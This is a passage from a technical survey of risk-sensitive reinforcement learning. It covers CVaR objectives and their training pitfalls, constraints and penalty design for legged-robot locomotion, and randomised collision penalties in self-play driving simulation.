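Critics also tend to overestimate returns, because a learner that picks the highest estimate often picks one that is too high by chance. *D2 Actor Critic* (2025) notes that in a distributional critic this can distort whole regions of the distribution. It trains two critics and uses the entire distribution from the one with the lower average. This made training more stable, but the critic with the lower average doesn't always predict the worse tail. If one predicts an average of 5 and a 1% quantile of −10, and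 the other an average of 6 and a 1% quantile of −50, the rule selects the first and discards the lower quantile.

*Online Inference in Distributional Temporal-Difference Learning* (Peng and Zhang, 2026) puts error bars on quantiles and conditional value at risk by running extra copies of the critic on the same experience. Each copy randomly skips an update or doubles the update's size. The differences between the copies indicate how uncertain the estimate is. The proof assumes a fixed policy and a finite number of states, so with a neural network the error bars could miss errors that all the copies share.

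Running new episodes to evaluate a policy may be too dangerous or expensive, particularly in medicine. *A Principled Path to Fitted Distributional Evaluation* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) estimates a policy's distribution of returns from data that another policy collected. It shows that some common measures for comparing distributions perform poorly in this task. Even a good measure can't recover the tail if the data contain too few of the bad outcomes that the policy being evaluated might cause.

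## Training for the worst outcomes with conditional value at risk

A critic can accurately predict a rare disaster without changing the policy, because most policies choose actions by their average predicted return. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) changes the objective so that the learner maximises its average return over the worst share of episodes, such as the worst 10%, while the rewards stay the same.

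### Value at risk and CVaR

Suppose policy A returns 10 in 90% of episodes and −20 in the other 10%, while policy B always returns 5. A has the higher mean, 7, so an ordinary learner chooses it. A learner that maximises CVaR at 20% looks instead at the average return over the worst 20% of episodes. For A, half of those episodes return −20 and half return 10, so the average is −5. For B the average is 5, so this learner chooses B.

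CVaR is the average return in the worst share of episodes, usually written α. *Value at risk* (VaR) is the α-quantile of the return. At α = 20%, VaR is 10 for A and 5 for B, so maximising it favours A. This would hold even if A's bad outcome were −2,000, because VaR doesn't depend on how far returns fall below the quantile. For this reason, Luo and Delage (2026), in *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients*, warn that maximising a single quantile may not prevent catastrophes.

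At α = 1, CVaR is the ordinary mean. For policy A, CVaR equals 10 − 3/α when α is at least 0.1, so the learner selects B for any α below 0.6.

Many papers describe CVaR as the average of all returns at or below VaR. This description is correct if returns vary continuously, but for policy A the average would include every episode and give 7 instead of −5. When several returns are tied at VaR, code should count only enough of them to reach the share α.

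Rockafellar and Uryasev published a formula in 2000 that makes CVaR easier to optimise:

CVaR = max over y of { y − (1/α) E[max(y − R, 0)] }

Here R is the return and y is a trial threshold. For policy A at α = 0.2, y = 10 gives 10 − 5 × (0.1 × 30) = −5, where 5 is 1/α and 0.1 × 30 is the average shortfall of R below y. By comparison, y = 5 gives −7.5 and y = 12 gives −13. The threshold that gives the highest value is the value at risk (VaR), which is 10 here. Once y is fixed, the policy only has to minimise an ordinary average, the shortfall below y, and returns above y earn nothing extra.

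### The sampled CVaR gradient

Tamar, Glassner and Mannor (2015), in *Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling*, derived a policy gradient for CVaR and used it to train a Tetris controller. Each update has four steps:

1. Run N episodes with the current policy and record their returns.
2. Sort the returns and take the one at position αN, rounded up, as the estimate v of VaR.
3. Keep only the episodes with returns at or below v, and give each the weight (R − v)/(αN).
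4. Multiply each weight by the sum of ∇ log π(a | s) over the episode, add up the results and move the policy's parameters in that direction.

In a batch of 20 episodes with α = 0.2, the four lowest returns might be −20, −8, −3 and 2. Then v = 2, and the weights before division by 4 are −22, −10, −5 and 0. No weight is ever positive, so the update makes the actions in bad episodes less likely, and other actions gain probability only because probabilities must sum to one.

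Subtracting v is essential because a change in the policy also changes which episodes belong to the tail, and only a baseline equal to the VaR corrects for this. In the ordinary policy gradient, any constant baseline gives the right average update. Tamar and colleagues give an example in which omitting v makes the gradient error arbitrarily large. Even with v, the estimate has some bias, which shrinks in proportion to 1/√N.

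### How training fails

The most obvious problem is that the learner discards most of its episodes, 95% of them at α = 0.05. Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues note in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) that α is often between 0.01 and 0.05, so a batch of 400 episodes may leave only four to 20 to learn from. The usual sign of this problem is a CVaR curve that jumps around between updates and becomes steadier with larger batches.

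The gradient also vanishes when all the returns in the tail are equal, because every weight R − v is then zero. Suppose a completed trip returns 1, a crash returns −9 and α = 0.05. Reducing the crash rate from 20% to 10% leaves CVaR at −9, because the worst 5% of episodes are still all crashes. CVaR improves only once the crash rate falls below 5%, reaching −1 at a rate of 1% and 0.8 at 0.1%. An engineer can recognise this problem by policy updates that shrink to zero while returns still vary within each batch.

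Greenberg and colleagues proved that with 400 episodes per batch, α = 0.05 and a quarter of the policy's episodes tied at the lowest return, the chance of escaping within a million updates is below one in ten million.

They call a related problem *blindness to success* and demonstrate it in a maze. Reaching the goal earns 16 points, and each step loses 1, up to a total of 32. The short path crosses a zone where a guard is present in 20% of episodes and, when present, takes away an average of 32 points. This penalty follows an exponential distribution. It averages 6.4 points over all crossings, but about 76 over the worst 5%. The short path therefore has a better mean return than a longer path around the guard, but a worse CVaR.

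During training, the standard CVaR learner took the long path in up to half of its episodes, but none of these fell in the worst 5%. In most batches, the worst episodes reached neither the guard nor the goal and all scored −32, so the gradient also vanished. An engineer can detect blindness to success by comparing how often a promising behaviour occurs in the whole batch with how often it occurs in the part used for training.

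### When the best action depends on past luck

The policy that maximises CVaR may need to depend on more than the current state. Suppose an agent first receives 0 or 20 points with equal probability. It then reaches the same state either way and chooses between a certain 6 points and a gamble that yields 15 points with 80% probability and −10 otherwise.

| Policy | Mean return | CVaR at 50% |
|---|---|---|
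| Always take the 6 | 16 | 6 |
| Always gamble | 20 | 9 |
| Gamble only after getting 0 | 18 | 10 |
| Gamble only after getting 20 | 18 | 6 |

The best policy under CVaR takes the risky option after bad luck and the safe option after good luck. Episodes that start with bad luck fall in the worst half whatever the agent does, and only the average within that half matters. After good luck, the safe option keeps the episode out of that half. This may surprise designers who expect CVaR to make an agent cautious everywhere.

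An agent that sees only the current state can't tell the two cases apart, so its CVaR is at most 9. The standard remedy, which Bäuerle and Ott proposed in 2011, is to make the reward collected so far part of the state. With a threshold of y = 15, an agent that got 0 has an expected shortfall of 5 if it gambles and 9 if it doesn't. An agent that got 20 has an expected shortfall of 1 if it gambles and none if it doesn't.

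In that formulation, the learner receives its whole reward at the end of the episode, which makes learning slow. In *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity*, Muni, Taboga and colleagues (2026) instead reward each step for how much it reduces the shortfall. If the threshold is 15, gaining 20 points gives a reward of 15, and later losing 8 of them gives a reward of −3, because the total falls to 12.

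The experiments used a grid with a penalty of 1 for each step and 10 for entering a crater. One training run covers every value of α, because the agent can start from a different threshold for each. As α fell, the agent switched to a longer route with less risk of entering a crater. At small α, it achieved a better CVaR than an agent trained to optimize the mean. The method stored its values in a table, so these results don't show how well it works with neural networks.

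Many methods leave out the running total for simplicity. This loses nothing if the best policy happens not to need it.

### Risk over the whole return and risk at every step

CVaR of the whole return, often called *static* CVaR, is the average return over the worst episodes. *Nested* or *dynamic* CVaR applies the measure at every step, to the reward plus the already adjusted value of the next state. The two can give very different results. For 100 tosses of a fair coin that pays +1 or −1, static CVaR at 20% is about −14. Nested CVaR at the same level is −100, the result of losing every toss, because the worst 20% of outcomes for each toss are all −1.

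*Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) explains two practical advantages of nested CVaR. The best policy depends only on the current state, and a plan that looks best at the start still looks best later. But the pessimism compounds at every step. In the gambling example, the worst half of the gamble averages 5, so a policy optimized for nested CVaR always takes the certain 6. This gives a whole-return CVaR of 6 instead of 10.

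A distributional critic doesn't automatically solve this problem. A policy that picks the action with the highest CVaR of the remaining return also always takes the 6 here. Muni and colleagues cite a 2022 proof by Lim and Malik that such methods generally optimise neither form of CVaR.

Another approach keeps the whole-return objective but tracks a changing risk level α instead of the running total. *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which a popular version of this approach estimates a CVaR of 100 for actions whose true CVaR is 0. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (Godbout and Durand, 2025) describes a task in which starting risk levels of 25%, 50% and 75% all lead to the same state with the same tracked level, yet each requires a different action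 there. No single policy based on the state and that level can therefore be best for all three.

### Making better use of the data

Greenberg and colleagues combined two remedies. During training, α starts at 1, which gives the ordinary mean, and falls steadily to its target over the first 80% of updates. A sampler also learns which conditions produce low returns and selects them more often, for example by making the guard appear more frequently. Together, these remedies let the agent learn from successful episodes early in training without becoming indifferent to risk.

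In the maze, the agent learned the long path only when the schedule and the sampler were combined. With the schedule alone, it learned the short path, and with the sampler alone, it still did not learn from successful episodes. In a simulated driving game, the agent followed an erratic car that occasionally braked hard. With α = 0.01 and 400 episodes per update, the combined method reduced the CVaR of the cost by 28% compared with the baselines. The standard CVaR gradient did worse than ordinary training even on CVaR. The sampler requires some control over the training conditions, which is easy in most simulators but often impossible with recorded data.

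*Return capping* keeps every episode but lowers any return above a cap to the cap. Mead, Costen and colleagues (2025) proved in *Return Capping* that maximising the average capped return also maximises CVaR if the cap equals the VaR of the best policy. Since nobody knows that value in advance, the algorithm moves the cap towards the current policy's VaR after each update, keeping it at or above a chosen minimum.

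In a harder version of the guarded maze, with no limit on the total step cost, all six training runs with return capping found the best path under CVaR, compared with two of six for a version of PPO trained only on the worst episodes and none for the standard gradient. These results depended heavily on the minimum cap. Setting the minimum to the theoretically correct value made the policy settle on the short path, while a lower value let the policy explore longer paths.

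*Policy mixing* combines a policy trained for the mean with an adjustable one that learns to be cautious. It works best if both policies choose the same action in most states. In a lunar landing task where landing on one side of the area gave the best mean and landing on the other gave the best CVaR, Mead and colleagues found that the mixture converged to the policy with the best mean.

Luo and Delage's quantile-gradient method uses the fact that CVaR is the average of all the quantiles below α. Unlike CVaR itself, each quantile of the whole return has its own form of the Bellman equation, so a critic can learn it from every episode. The method has four steps:

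1. Draw a quantile level between 0 and α at the start of each episode.
2. After each reward, calculate the return still needed to reach that quantile and find the level it corresponds to in the new state.
3. Use the critic to calculate an advantage for each action at the current level.
4. Combine the resulting gradient with the sampled CVaR gradient.

In two of the three test tasks, they gave both gradients equal weight at first and later removed the quantile gradient.

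They compared it with four other CVaR methods and with ordinary policy-gradient training, using 10 runs per method and only 20 episodes per update. The sampled gradient therefore used only two episodes per update in the maze, where α = 0.1, and four elsewhere, where α = 0.2. The predictive method in the table estimates the probability that an episode will end in the tail and scales its rewards accordingly.

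| Method | Maze | Lunar lander | Inverted pendulum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled CVaR gradient | No reasonable policy | Slow to reach high returns | Cautious, but slow to learn |
| Predictive method | Early progress, then failure | No reasonable policy | High return, not consistently cautious |
| Return capping | High return, cautious in only some runs | High return, not consistently cautious | High return, not consistently cautious |
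| Policy mixing | Not compared | Slightly better than the sampled gradient | Faster than the sampled gradient, slower than the rest |
| Quantile gradient | Quickly and stably cautious | Landed almost always on the safer side | High return and cautious |

The quantile method also achieved the highest CVaR in the lander and pendulum tasks. Its advantage over return capping is less certain, because Luo and Delage removed PPO's limit on policy changes from all the methods to make the comparison fairer, and return capping may do better with that limit. They haven't proved that the quantile part of the method converges from an arbitrary starting point.

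A distributional critic can also reduce waste. Yu, Xiao and Ying (2024), in *On the Approximation and Convergence of Distributional Policy Gradient Algorithms*, calculate the CVaR gradient from a learned distribution with fixed bins, similar to C51. In a small grid world with a cliff, this method took far fewer samples than the sampled gradient.

All these experiments ran in simulation, and many used tasks designed so that the best policy under CVaR differs clearly from the one with the best mean. Such experiments are good tests of whether an algorithm can learn caution, but weak evidence of how much CVaR would improve a deployed robot or vehicle. Luo and Delage left out two common walking tasks because agents could score well by wandering near the start, which made caution hard to recognise.

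### Limiting CVaR instead of maximising it

An engineer who mainly wants a high average return can maximise it subject to a limit on the CVaR of the cost, where the worst outcomes are the highest costs. The earlier policy, with a cost of 625 in one episode out of 25 and none in the rest, meets an average limit of 25. But its worst 10% of episodes have an average cost of 250, so a CVaR limit of 100 would rule it out.

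With a Lagrange multiplier λ and a CVaR limit d, the learner maximises

J_R − λ( y + (1/α) E[max(C − y, 0)] − d )

where J_R is the expected return and C is an episode's total cost. Training adjusts y to make the expression in brackets as small as possible. The policy then pays λ/α for each unit of cost above y and nothing for cost below it. If λ = 0.5 and α = 0.1, each unit above y costs 5. A policy that often has small costs and one that rarely has large costs therefore face very different penalties, even if their average costs are equal.

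Tamar and colleagues consider this a straightforward extension of their gradient, but in practice the policy, y and λ all change during training, and both y and λ depend on a noisy estimate of the tail. Prashanth and Fu noted in 2018 that CVaR limits still needed a less noisy estimation method. They also point out that limits in general, such as a maximum acceptable delay, are easier to interpret than an abstract setting for risk aversion.

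### Choosing α and testing the result

The value of α should depend on how often the bad outcome occurs. While α is below the current crash rate, the tail contains only crashes, and making them rarer doesn't improve the objective. If α is far above the crash rate, the tail consists mostly of ordinary episodes. An engineer can start with α above the early crash rate and lower it as the policy improves. Greenberg and colleagues use roughly this schedule.

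CVaR doesn't remove the need for a realistic penalty when crashes are very rare. If the crash probability q is below α, the break-even penalty for a trip worth G becomes

P = G(α − q)/q

If a trip is worth 1 and one trip in 100,000 ends in a crash, P falls from about 100,000 under the ordinary mean to 999 under conditional value at risk with α = 0.01. Crashes still make up only one in a thousand of the worst 1% of trips.

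A small α also makes testing expensive. The table assumes normally distributed returns and gives errors in standard deviations of the return.

| α | Tail episodes in 1,000 | Typical error of CVaR | Episodes needed for an error of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the mean) | 1,000 | 0.03 | 400 |
| 0.2 | 200 | 0.05 | 940 |
| 0.05 | 50 | 0.08 | 2,400 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 0.15 | 8,400 |

Muni and colleagues used 10,000 test episodes per policy, which leaves 100 in the tail at α = 0.01. Policies with rare, extreme losses need more test episodes than the table indicates, because a test may miss those losses.

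CVaR estimates from small samples also tend to be too high. Averaging the worst returns in a sample amounts to choosing the threshold y that gives the highest value for that sample, and this value is on average higher than the true CVaR. Picking the checkpoint with the highest measured CVaR from many adds to the bias, because luck probably contributed to its score. The engineer should therefore run the chosen policy on new episodes and report the CVaR from those episodes, along with the mean return and the number of episodes in the tail.

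## Penalties and constraints in robot training

Most engineers who train walking robots still maximise an average return. They write one reward with many small penalties and adjust the weights until the robot moves well. Since about 2023, some have replaced most of those penalties with constraints and tested the results on real robots.

### A typical walking reward

A legged robot usually learns a policy in simulation, and the policy then runs on the real machine. The main reward measures how closely the robot follows a commanded speed and turning rate. *Learning to Walk With Less* (2025) calls this the task component of the reward. The style component discourages bouncing, rocking, high torque and abrupt changes of action.

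*HORIZON* (2026), a training method for legged robots, has 14 reward terms, of which 11 have negative weights. The table shows the values of some of these terms at a single step, before any scaling by step length.

| What the robot does | Weight | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Matches the commanded velocity exactly | 1.25 | +1.25 |
| Matches the commanded turning rate exactly | 1.25 | +1.25 |
| Moves its body up or down at 0.1 m/s | −2.0 | −0.02 |
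| Holds its body 3 cm from the target height | −5.0 | −0.0045 |
| Tilts its body by 10° | −2.5 | −0.075 |
| Holds four hip joints 0.1 radians from their default angles | −0.4 | −0.16 |
| Lies on its side | −2.5 | −2.5 |

The largest weight gives the smallest penalty here because the formula squares a height error of a few hundredths of a metre. A weight is therefore hard to interpret without its formula and units. Weights also vary widely between projects that use the same formula. *HORIZON* penalises rocking with a weight of −0.05, while *FT-WBC* (2026), which trains a legged robot with an arm, uses −0.001.

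Penalties for discrete events tend to have larger weights. *CLOT* (2026), a system for controlling a humanoid remotely, uses −2 for slipping feet, −20 for stumbling, −30 for collisions and −200 for ending an episode early. It also rewards the time the feet spend in the air, with a weight of +160. That term probably applies only when a foot lands, as in much walking code, so it needs a large weight to have any effect.

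### The fall penalty in Isaac Lab

Isaac Lab is Nvidia's open-source framework for training robots in simulation. Its reward for H1, a humanoid made by Unitree, gives a fall a weight of −200, according to a copy of the code in Modulabs' *H1 RewardsCfg 설정*. The learner receives a much smaller penalty because Isaac Lab multiplies every weight by the length of a policy step. With the settings in Isaac Lab's *Hydra Configuration System*, the physics runs in steps of 0.005 seconds and the policy acts on every fourth one, so a policy step lasts 0.02 seconds and the penalty is −200 × 0.02 = −4.

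A full episode lasts 20 seconds, or 1,000 policy steps. H1 can earn at most 20 for following the commanded velocity and 20 for the turning rate, so the penalty for a fall cancels the reward from two seconds of perfect tracking. Real returns are lower. *[WIP][Rough Locomotion] Part 3* (hujc7, 2026), a draft change to Isaac Lab, reports a return of about +18 over some 980 steps for a trained G1, another Unitree humanoid. H1's fall penalty is a little over a fifth of that return.

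Falling also ends the episode. A robot that earns a reward of 18 over 980 steps gets about 0.018 per step, so at γ = 0.99 it loses about 1.8 in discounted future reward when it falls. Adding the explicit penalty brings the total loss to about 5.8.

mjlab's *Rewards*, the documentation of a similar framework, explains why such code multiplies weights by the time step. A task then gives the same expected return at 50 steps per second as at 200. This works for rewards that accumulate at every step, but a fall happens only once. At 200 steps per second, a weight of −200 gives a penalty of −1 instead of −4, while the reward for 20 seconds of walking stays the same. An engineer who changes the control rate should therefore adjust the weights of one-off events.

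The scaling also makes published penalties hard to compare. The humanoid task in Isaac Lab's *Modifying an existing Direct RL Environment* sets the penalty for falling at −1.0. If that task applies the penalty without scaling, H1's scaled penalty is four times as large, not 200 times.

### Why some code clips the reward at zero

Penalties can outweigh rewards while a robot is still learning to stand. Arm's *Train a Humanoid Locomotion Policy with Isaac Lab on DGX Spark* includes a training log for the H1 humanoid. At iteration 15 of 3,000, the average episode lasted 61 steps and had a return of −5.35. If every episode ended in a fall, the fall penalty contributed −4 of that return, and the other steps averaged about −0.022 each.

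At γ = 0.99, continuing forever at that rate would be worth −2.2. Without a fall penalty, the robot would do better to fall immediately and score 0, but the penalty of −4 makes falling worse than continuing.

Clipping solves the same problem in another way. *Legged robot config*, the settings page of the LeggedGym-Ex training framework, lists a fall penalty of zero and a switch, on by default, that replaces a negative total reward at any step with zero. Staying upright then never scores worse than falling, and it scores better if the total reward is positive at any step.

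However, clipping hides differences between steps with a negative total reward. Totals of −0.1 and −5 both become 0, so the immediate reward does not favour the milder step. Clipping can also favour short, violent movements. Suppose a robot earns 1 per step for tracking and has penalties totalling 1.2 over two steps. If the penalties are spread evenly, it earns 0.8 in total. If they all fall in one step, it earns 0 for that step and 1 for the other, for a total of 1. An engineer who combines clipping with a fall penalty must subtract the penalty after clipping, or most of it will disappear.

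Limiting individual terms is less drastic. In Isaac Lab's *Source code for isaaclab.envs.mdp.rewards*, the penalty for exceeding a joint's speed limit stops growing once the excess reaches 1 radian per second, which avoids huge penalties, according to a comment in the code. *SSR* (2026), a method for humanoids on rough ground, writes several style terms as rewards. An upright body earns up to 0.5, and a tilted one earns less, but never below zero. *HORIZON* discourages tilting with a penalty instead, so the number of penalties in a reward depends partly on how the engineer chose to write it.

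### One reward coefficient for seven robots

*Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints* (Kim, Oh and colleagues, 2023) lists earlier walking controllers with 6 to 14 reward terms and notes that tuning such a reward often takes months. Engineers must repeat much of this work for each new robot. For example, according to an automated review of an early version of hujc7's change, G1's 14 finger joints make its penalty for abrupt actions three times as large as H1's.

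Kim and colleagues kept only three reward terms: command tracking, torque and smoothness. All three are penalties, so the reward is never above zero. They turned the other requirements into 11 constraints. Six limit how often something happens, such as a joint leaving its allowed range or the trunk touching the ground. The other five limit averages, such as the speed of a foot while it is on the ground.

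They enforce the constraints with a *logarithmic barrier* instead of a Lagrange multiplier. The learner maximises

J_R + Σ log(dₖ − J_Cₖ)/t

where J_R is the expected return, J_Cₖ is the expected discounted total of cost k, dₖ is its limit and t sets how steep the barrier is. The price of one more unit of cost is 1/(t(dₖ − J_Cₖ)), which rises as the cost approaches the limit. A limit of 2.5% of steps corresponds to a discounted total of 2.5 at γ = 0.99. With t = 100, the price is 0.01 when the cost is 1.5, 0.1 when it is 2.4 and 1 when it is 2.49. A constraint that the robot satisfies easily therefore has almost no effect.

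The logarithm is undefined when the cost is above the limit, as it usually is for an untrained robot. Kim and colleagues therefore set a temporary limit slightly above the current cost after each update. If the cost is 20 and the true limit is 2.5, a margin of 2% of the true limit gives a temporary limit of 20.05. The barrier then pushes the cost down, and the temporary limit falls with it until it reaches the true limit.

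Researchers trained six four-legged robots and the two-legged Atlas in simulation, with masses from 11 to 135 kg. They kept the tracking and smoothness coefficients at 10 and 0.06 and changed only the torque coefficient, which ranged from 0.001 for Atlas to 0.03 for the small Mini-cheetah. All seven policies met their constraints. Doubling the torque or smoothness coefficient on one robot, Raibo, caused no violations either, so an engineer could change what the robot optimises without rechecking every weight.

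The team then ran the policies on the real Raibo and Mini-cheetah robots. Raibo climbed slippery slopes of about 32° at 1 m/s, roughly twice the speed in earlier work. Over about 25 minutes of outdoor walking, its joints exceeded their angle limits 0.7% of the time, their speed limits 0.1% and their torque limits 0.2%. The allowance for each was 2.5%.

Besides tuning the single coefficient, Kim and colleagues adjusted body height, foot clearance and other limits to each robot's size, and chose Atlas's hip range from videos of it walking. These limits have physical units, which makes them easier to choose than a weight. The barrier also has settings to choose. Increasing either t or the margin for temporary limits tenfold let unwanted body motion rise to about 0.45, above the limit of 0.35.

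### Turning violations into a chance of termination

Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024), in *CaT*, short for Constraints as Terminations, avoid both barriers and cost critics. At each step, the algorithm calculates a termination probability δ from the worst current violation:

δ = max over i of pᵢ × min(1, violationᵢ / recent largest violationᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the highest termination probability that constraint i can cause. The algorithm multiplies the current reward and all future rewards by 1 − δ. The simulation continues, so the robot's policy can still learn how to recover.

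If a joint exceeds its torque limit by 0.5 newton-metres, the largest recent excess was 2 newton-metres and p is 0.25, then δ = 0.0625 and the robot loses about 6% of its current and future reward. If the violation continues for ten steps, later rewards count for about half their value. The method requires rewards to be zero or positive, because the robot could gain by violating a constraint if they were negative.

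Chane-Sane and colleagues set p to 1 for knee and body collisions and for hard foot impacts. For the other constraints, p rises from 0.05 to 0.25 during training. They also switch off the style constraints on uneven ground, because rules such as keeping the body level make climbing hard.

The policies from four training runs were each tested 10 times per obstacle on a real Solo-12, a light four-legged robot. The platform was about as high as the robot's body.

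| Obstacle | Tracking as a reward | Tracking as a constraint | Style constraints always on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stairs, forwards | 100% | 97.5% | 50% |
| Stairs, sideways | 42.5% | 85% | 40% |
| Slope | 97.5% | 95% | 30% |
| Platform | 77.5% | 85% | 17.5% |
| Average success | 79.4% | 90.6% | 34.4% |
| Time above the torque limit | 0.5% | 1.7% | 3.7% |

When tracking was a reward, the robot often did not walk onto the stairs sideways. Making tracking a constraint doubled its success there, but the robot exceeded its torque limit more often. Chane-Sane and colleagues suggest that this version explored riskier movements to satisfy the tracking constraint. Cameras around the course supplied the shape of the terrain, so the test provides little evidence of how well the robot would perform using its own sensors.

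Two stricter versions learned nothing and finished with a return of zero, even on flat ground in simulation. One ended all future reward at any violation, and the other set p to 1 for every constraint. An untrained robot nearly always violates at least one of the more than 60 constraint terms, so it probably never received enough reward to learn from. The standard version had a return of 683 and exceeded the torque limit 0.5% of the time, compared with 593 and 8% for the team's implementation of a more complex constrained method.

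### Training without a reward

*Constraints as Rewards* (Ishihara, Takasugi and colleagues, 2025) sets the reward to zero and describes the whole task with constraints. A Lagrange multiplier for each constraint then acts as a reward weight.

The robot Tachyon 3 has six telescopic legs with wheels and has to stand up from any pose. The constraints require each leg to finish within 0.001 radians and 1 mm of its target, and the body to finish level. The robot must also avoid falling over, touching the floor with its body or swinging a leg faster than 2 radians per second. It can otherwise take any pose on the way up, whereas a penalty on pose error at every step would discourage movements that temporarily increase the error.

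In simulation, the robot failed to reach the target pose when trained with any of five hand-written rewards, but reached it when trained with only the final-pose and fall constraints. Ishihara and colleagues do not claim that every reward would fail. A policy trained in simulation with all five kinds of constraint got the real robot to stand up from all 19 poses they tried, including nine harder ones with extended legs.

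The multipliers changed as the robot learned. The multiplier for falling settled early, because the robot soon learned not to fall. The multiplier for keeping the body level rose until about the middle of training and then dropped, which gave the remaining constraints more influence. The constraints still conflicted. Adding the level-body constraint cut the final tilt from about 4° or 5° to less than 0.1°, but the legs ended slightly further from their targets. The body also touched the floor 0.6% of the time, although a constraint prohibited any contact.

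PPO-Lagrangian and CaT both failed on this task. This is only weak evidence against them in general, because the main constraints apply only at the last step and provide no guidance before it. Both also failed in a simpler pendulum task when the constraint applied only at the end. Ishihara and colleagues trained with one simulated robot, which favours algorithms that reuse stored experience, while Chane-Sane and colleagues ran 4,096 in parallel.

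Some tasks have no natural threshold. Ishihara and colleagues give the example of walking as fast as possible and suggest combining a reward with constraints for such tasks.

### Adjustable caution

The algorithm that trained Tachyon 3 has a critic with 32 quantiles. It learned faster than the same algorithm with an ordinary critic, though both reached similar final performance. Ishihara and colleagues attribute the faster learning to the changing multipliers, which keep shifting the returns the critic must predict. The quantiles did not make the robot cautious, because the algorithm still optimized an average.

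*Learning Risk-Aware Quadrupedal Locomotion using Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Schneider, Frey and colleagues, 2023) presents a version of PPO that applies a risk measure to the critic's predicted distribution of returns and trains the policy on the result. An operator can adjust a single parameter while the robot is running to make it more risk-averse or more risk-seeking, without retuning the reward. The paper demonstrates this in simulation and on ANYmal, a four-legged robot.

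A risk-neutral robot might climb a step that a risk-averse one would avoid. An adjustable risk setting is useful when the same robot has to cross both a laboratory floor and a narrow ledge. The setting doesn't set a limit on falls, however, so the engineer still has to measure how often the robot falls at each value.

### Fewer coefficients, harder exploration

Robot training still usually combines rewards and penalties in a weighted sum. Isaac Lab and mjlab build rewards this way, and *HORIZON*, *FT-WBC*, *SSR* and *CLOT* publish tables of weights. *Flow Policy Gradients for Robot Control* (2026) tests a new algorithm with Isaac Lab's default weights, including a large penalty for humanoids that fall. Established weights make it easy to start a project and compare algorithms, which may be one reason constraints have not replaced weighted sums.

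Automating reward design is another way to avoid hand-tuning. *ROOT* (2026) prompts a language model to write the reward for Go2, a four-legged Unitree robot, as a sum of 6 to 12 terms. The prompt requires terms for orientation, body height, time in the air, gait and foot spacing.

Constraints are also spreading to more complicated robots. Engineers have used CaT's random terminations to train a humanoid to walk and handle objects, again with only a few reward terms. *FT-WBC* trains a robot with an arm by the more usual method of rewards and penalties. It first trains walking, with penalties for collisions and slipping feet, then adds manipulation rewards and revises the walking rewards.

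A constraint is easiest to justify for a hardware limit, because the motor's specification gives the threshold. Rules about style are harder to specify. Keeping the body level looks natural on flat ground, but requiring it stopped the Solo-12 robot from climbing in most attempts. A mild penalty lets the robot break such a rule when the terrain makes it worthwhile.

Constraints make exploration harder, so the successful methods all start with lenient settings. Kim and colleagues begin with loose limits, Chane-Sane and colleagues with low termination probabilities, and Ishihara and colleagues with multipliers at zero and starting poses close to upright. If a robot learns nothing, an engineer can loosen all the constraints, then tighten them one at a time to find the one that blocks learning.

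## Collision penalties in autonomous driving

Driving researchers mostly use the same kind of reward as robotics researchers, a weighted sum with many small penalties, but some have stopped looking for one best set of weights. GIGAFLOW, a simulator and training system from Apple, gives every simulated car its own collision penalty and includes the size of that penalty in the policy's input. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) used GIGAFLOW to train one policy on 1.6 billion km of simulated driving in under 10 days on a single machine with eight graphics processors.

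GIGAFLOW combines PPO with *self-play*, which means that the learning policy controls all the traffic. Up to 150 cars, lorries, cyclists and pedestrians share each simulated town, and each has to reach its own destination. The policy learns without any recordings of human drivers. These are the main terms of its reward:

| What the road user does | Reward | Range of the weight w |
|---|---|---|
| Reaches a waypoint or its destination | +1 | None |
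| Collides at v metres per second | −(w + 0.1v) | 0 to 3 |
| Leaves the road | −w | 0 to 3 |
| Crosses a stop line at a red light | −w | 0 to 1 |
| Accelerates, brakes or turns too sharply | −w per broken limit at each step | 0 to 0.1 |
| Drives in reverse | −w per second | 0.00025 to 0.0075 |
| Moves along its lane at more than 2.5 m/s | Up to +w per second | Fixed at 0.0025 |

At 15 m/s (54 km/h), the penalty for a collision is between 1.5 and 4.5, depending on the weight. Even the lower penalty makes braking worthwhile. Stopping from that speed at the simulator's limit of 5 m/s² takes about ten steps of 0.3 seconds and incurs a total penalty of a little over 1 at the highest comfort weight.

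Discounting can offset the penalty for running a red light. With a discount factor γ of 0.999 per step and an expected return of 3 beyond the junction, waiting 10 seconds lowers that return by about 0.1, but waiting two minutes lowers it by about 1, as much as the largest red-light penalty. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues therefore limited red lights to 10 seconds during training. They found that the trained cars also waited at much longer lights.

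### Random weights instead of one right penalty

GIGAFLOW draws reward weights at random for each road user at the start of an episode and gives them to the policy as inputs, alongside the positions of nearby traffic. The policy therefore learns to drive under any combination of weights in the sampled ranges. An engineer can then compare ten collision penalties by changing the inputs to one trained policy, instead of training ten policies, and keep the weights that give the best driving. A penalty outside the sampled range would still require a new training run.

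The random weights also make the traffic more varied. The policy sees the weights of the car it is controlling but not those of other cars, so a cautious car has to cope with neighbours that do little to avoid a crash. Random weights may also help prevent freezing, because cars with low penalties have more reason to keep moving early in training and their experience trains the same network.

The collision weight seems to have little influence on ordinary driving. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues drew 200 sets of weights, let the policy drive under each, and ranked the settings by how well they explained the differences between the resulting paths. The preferred position within the lane came first, and the collision weight was not among the top six. This makes sense if the policy usually gives up so little other reward to avoid a collision that almost any penalty is enough.

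### Training on surprises of either sign

Most steps of a drive barely change the policy. On an empty road, for example, the critic predicts the return accurately, so the advantage is close to zero. GIGAFLOW discards every step whose absolute advantage is below 1% of a running average of the largest advantage in each batch. If that average is 5, the threshold is 0.05, and GIGAFLOW discards a step with an advantage of −0.01. It keeps a step with an advantage of −3 just before a crash, and one with +0.4 where the car merged more smoothly than the critic predicted.

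The filter removed about 80% of steps and raised training speed from 0.53 to 1.2 million steps per second. Without it, the policy levelled off at a much lower score on one benchmark and failed to reach up to 5% of its goals in time.

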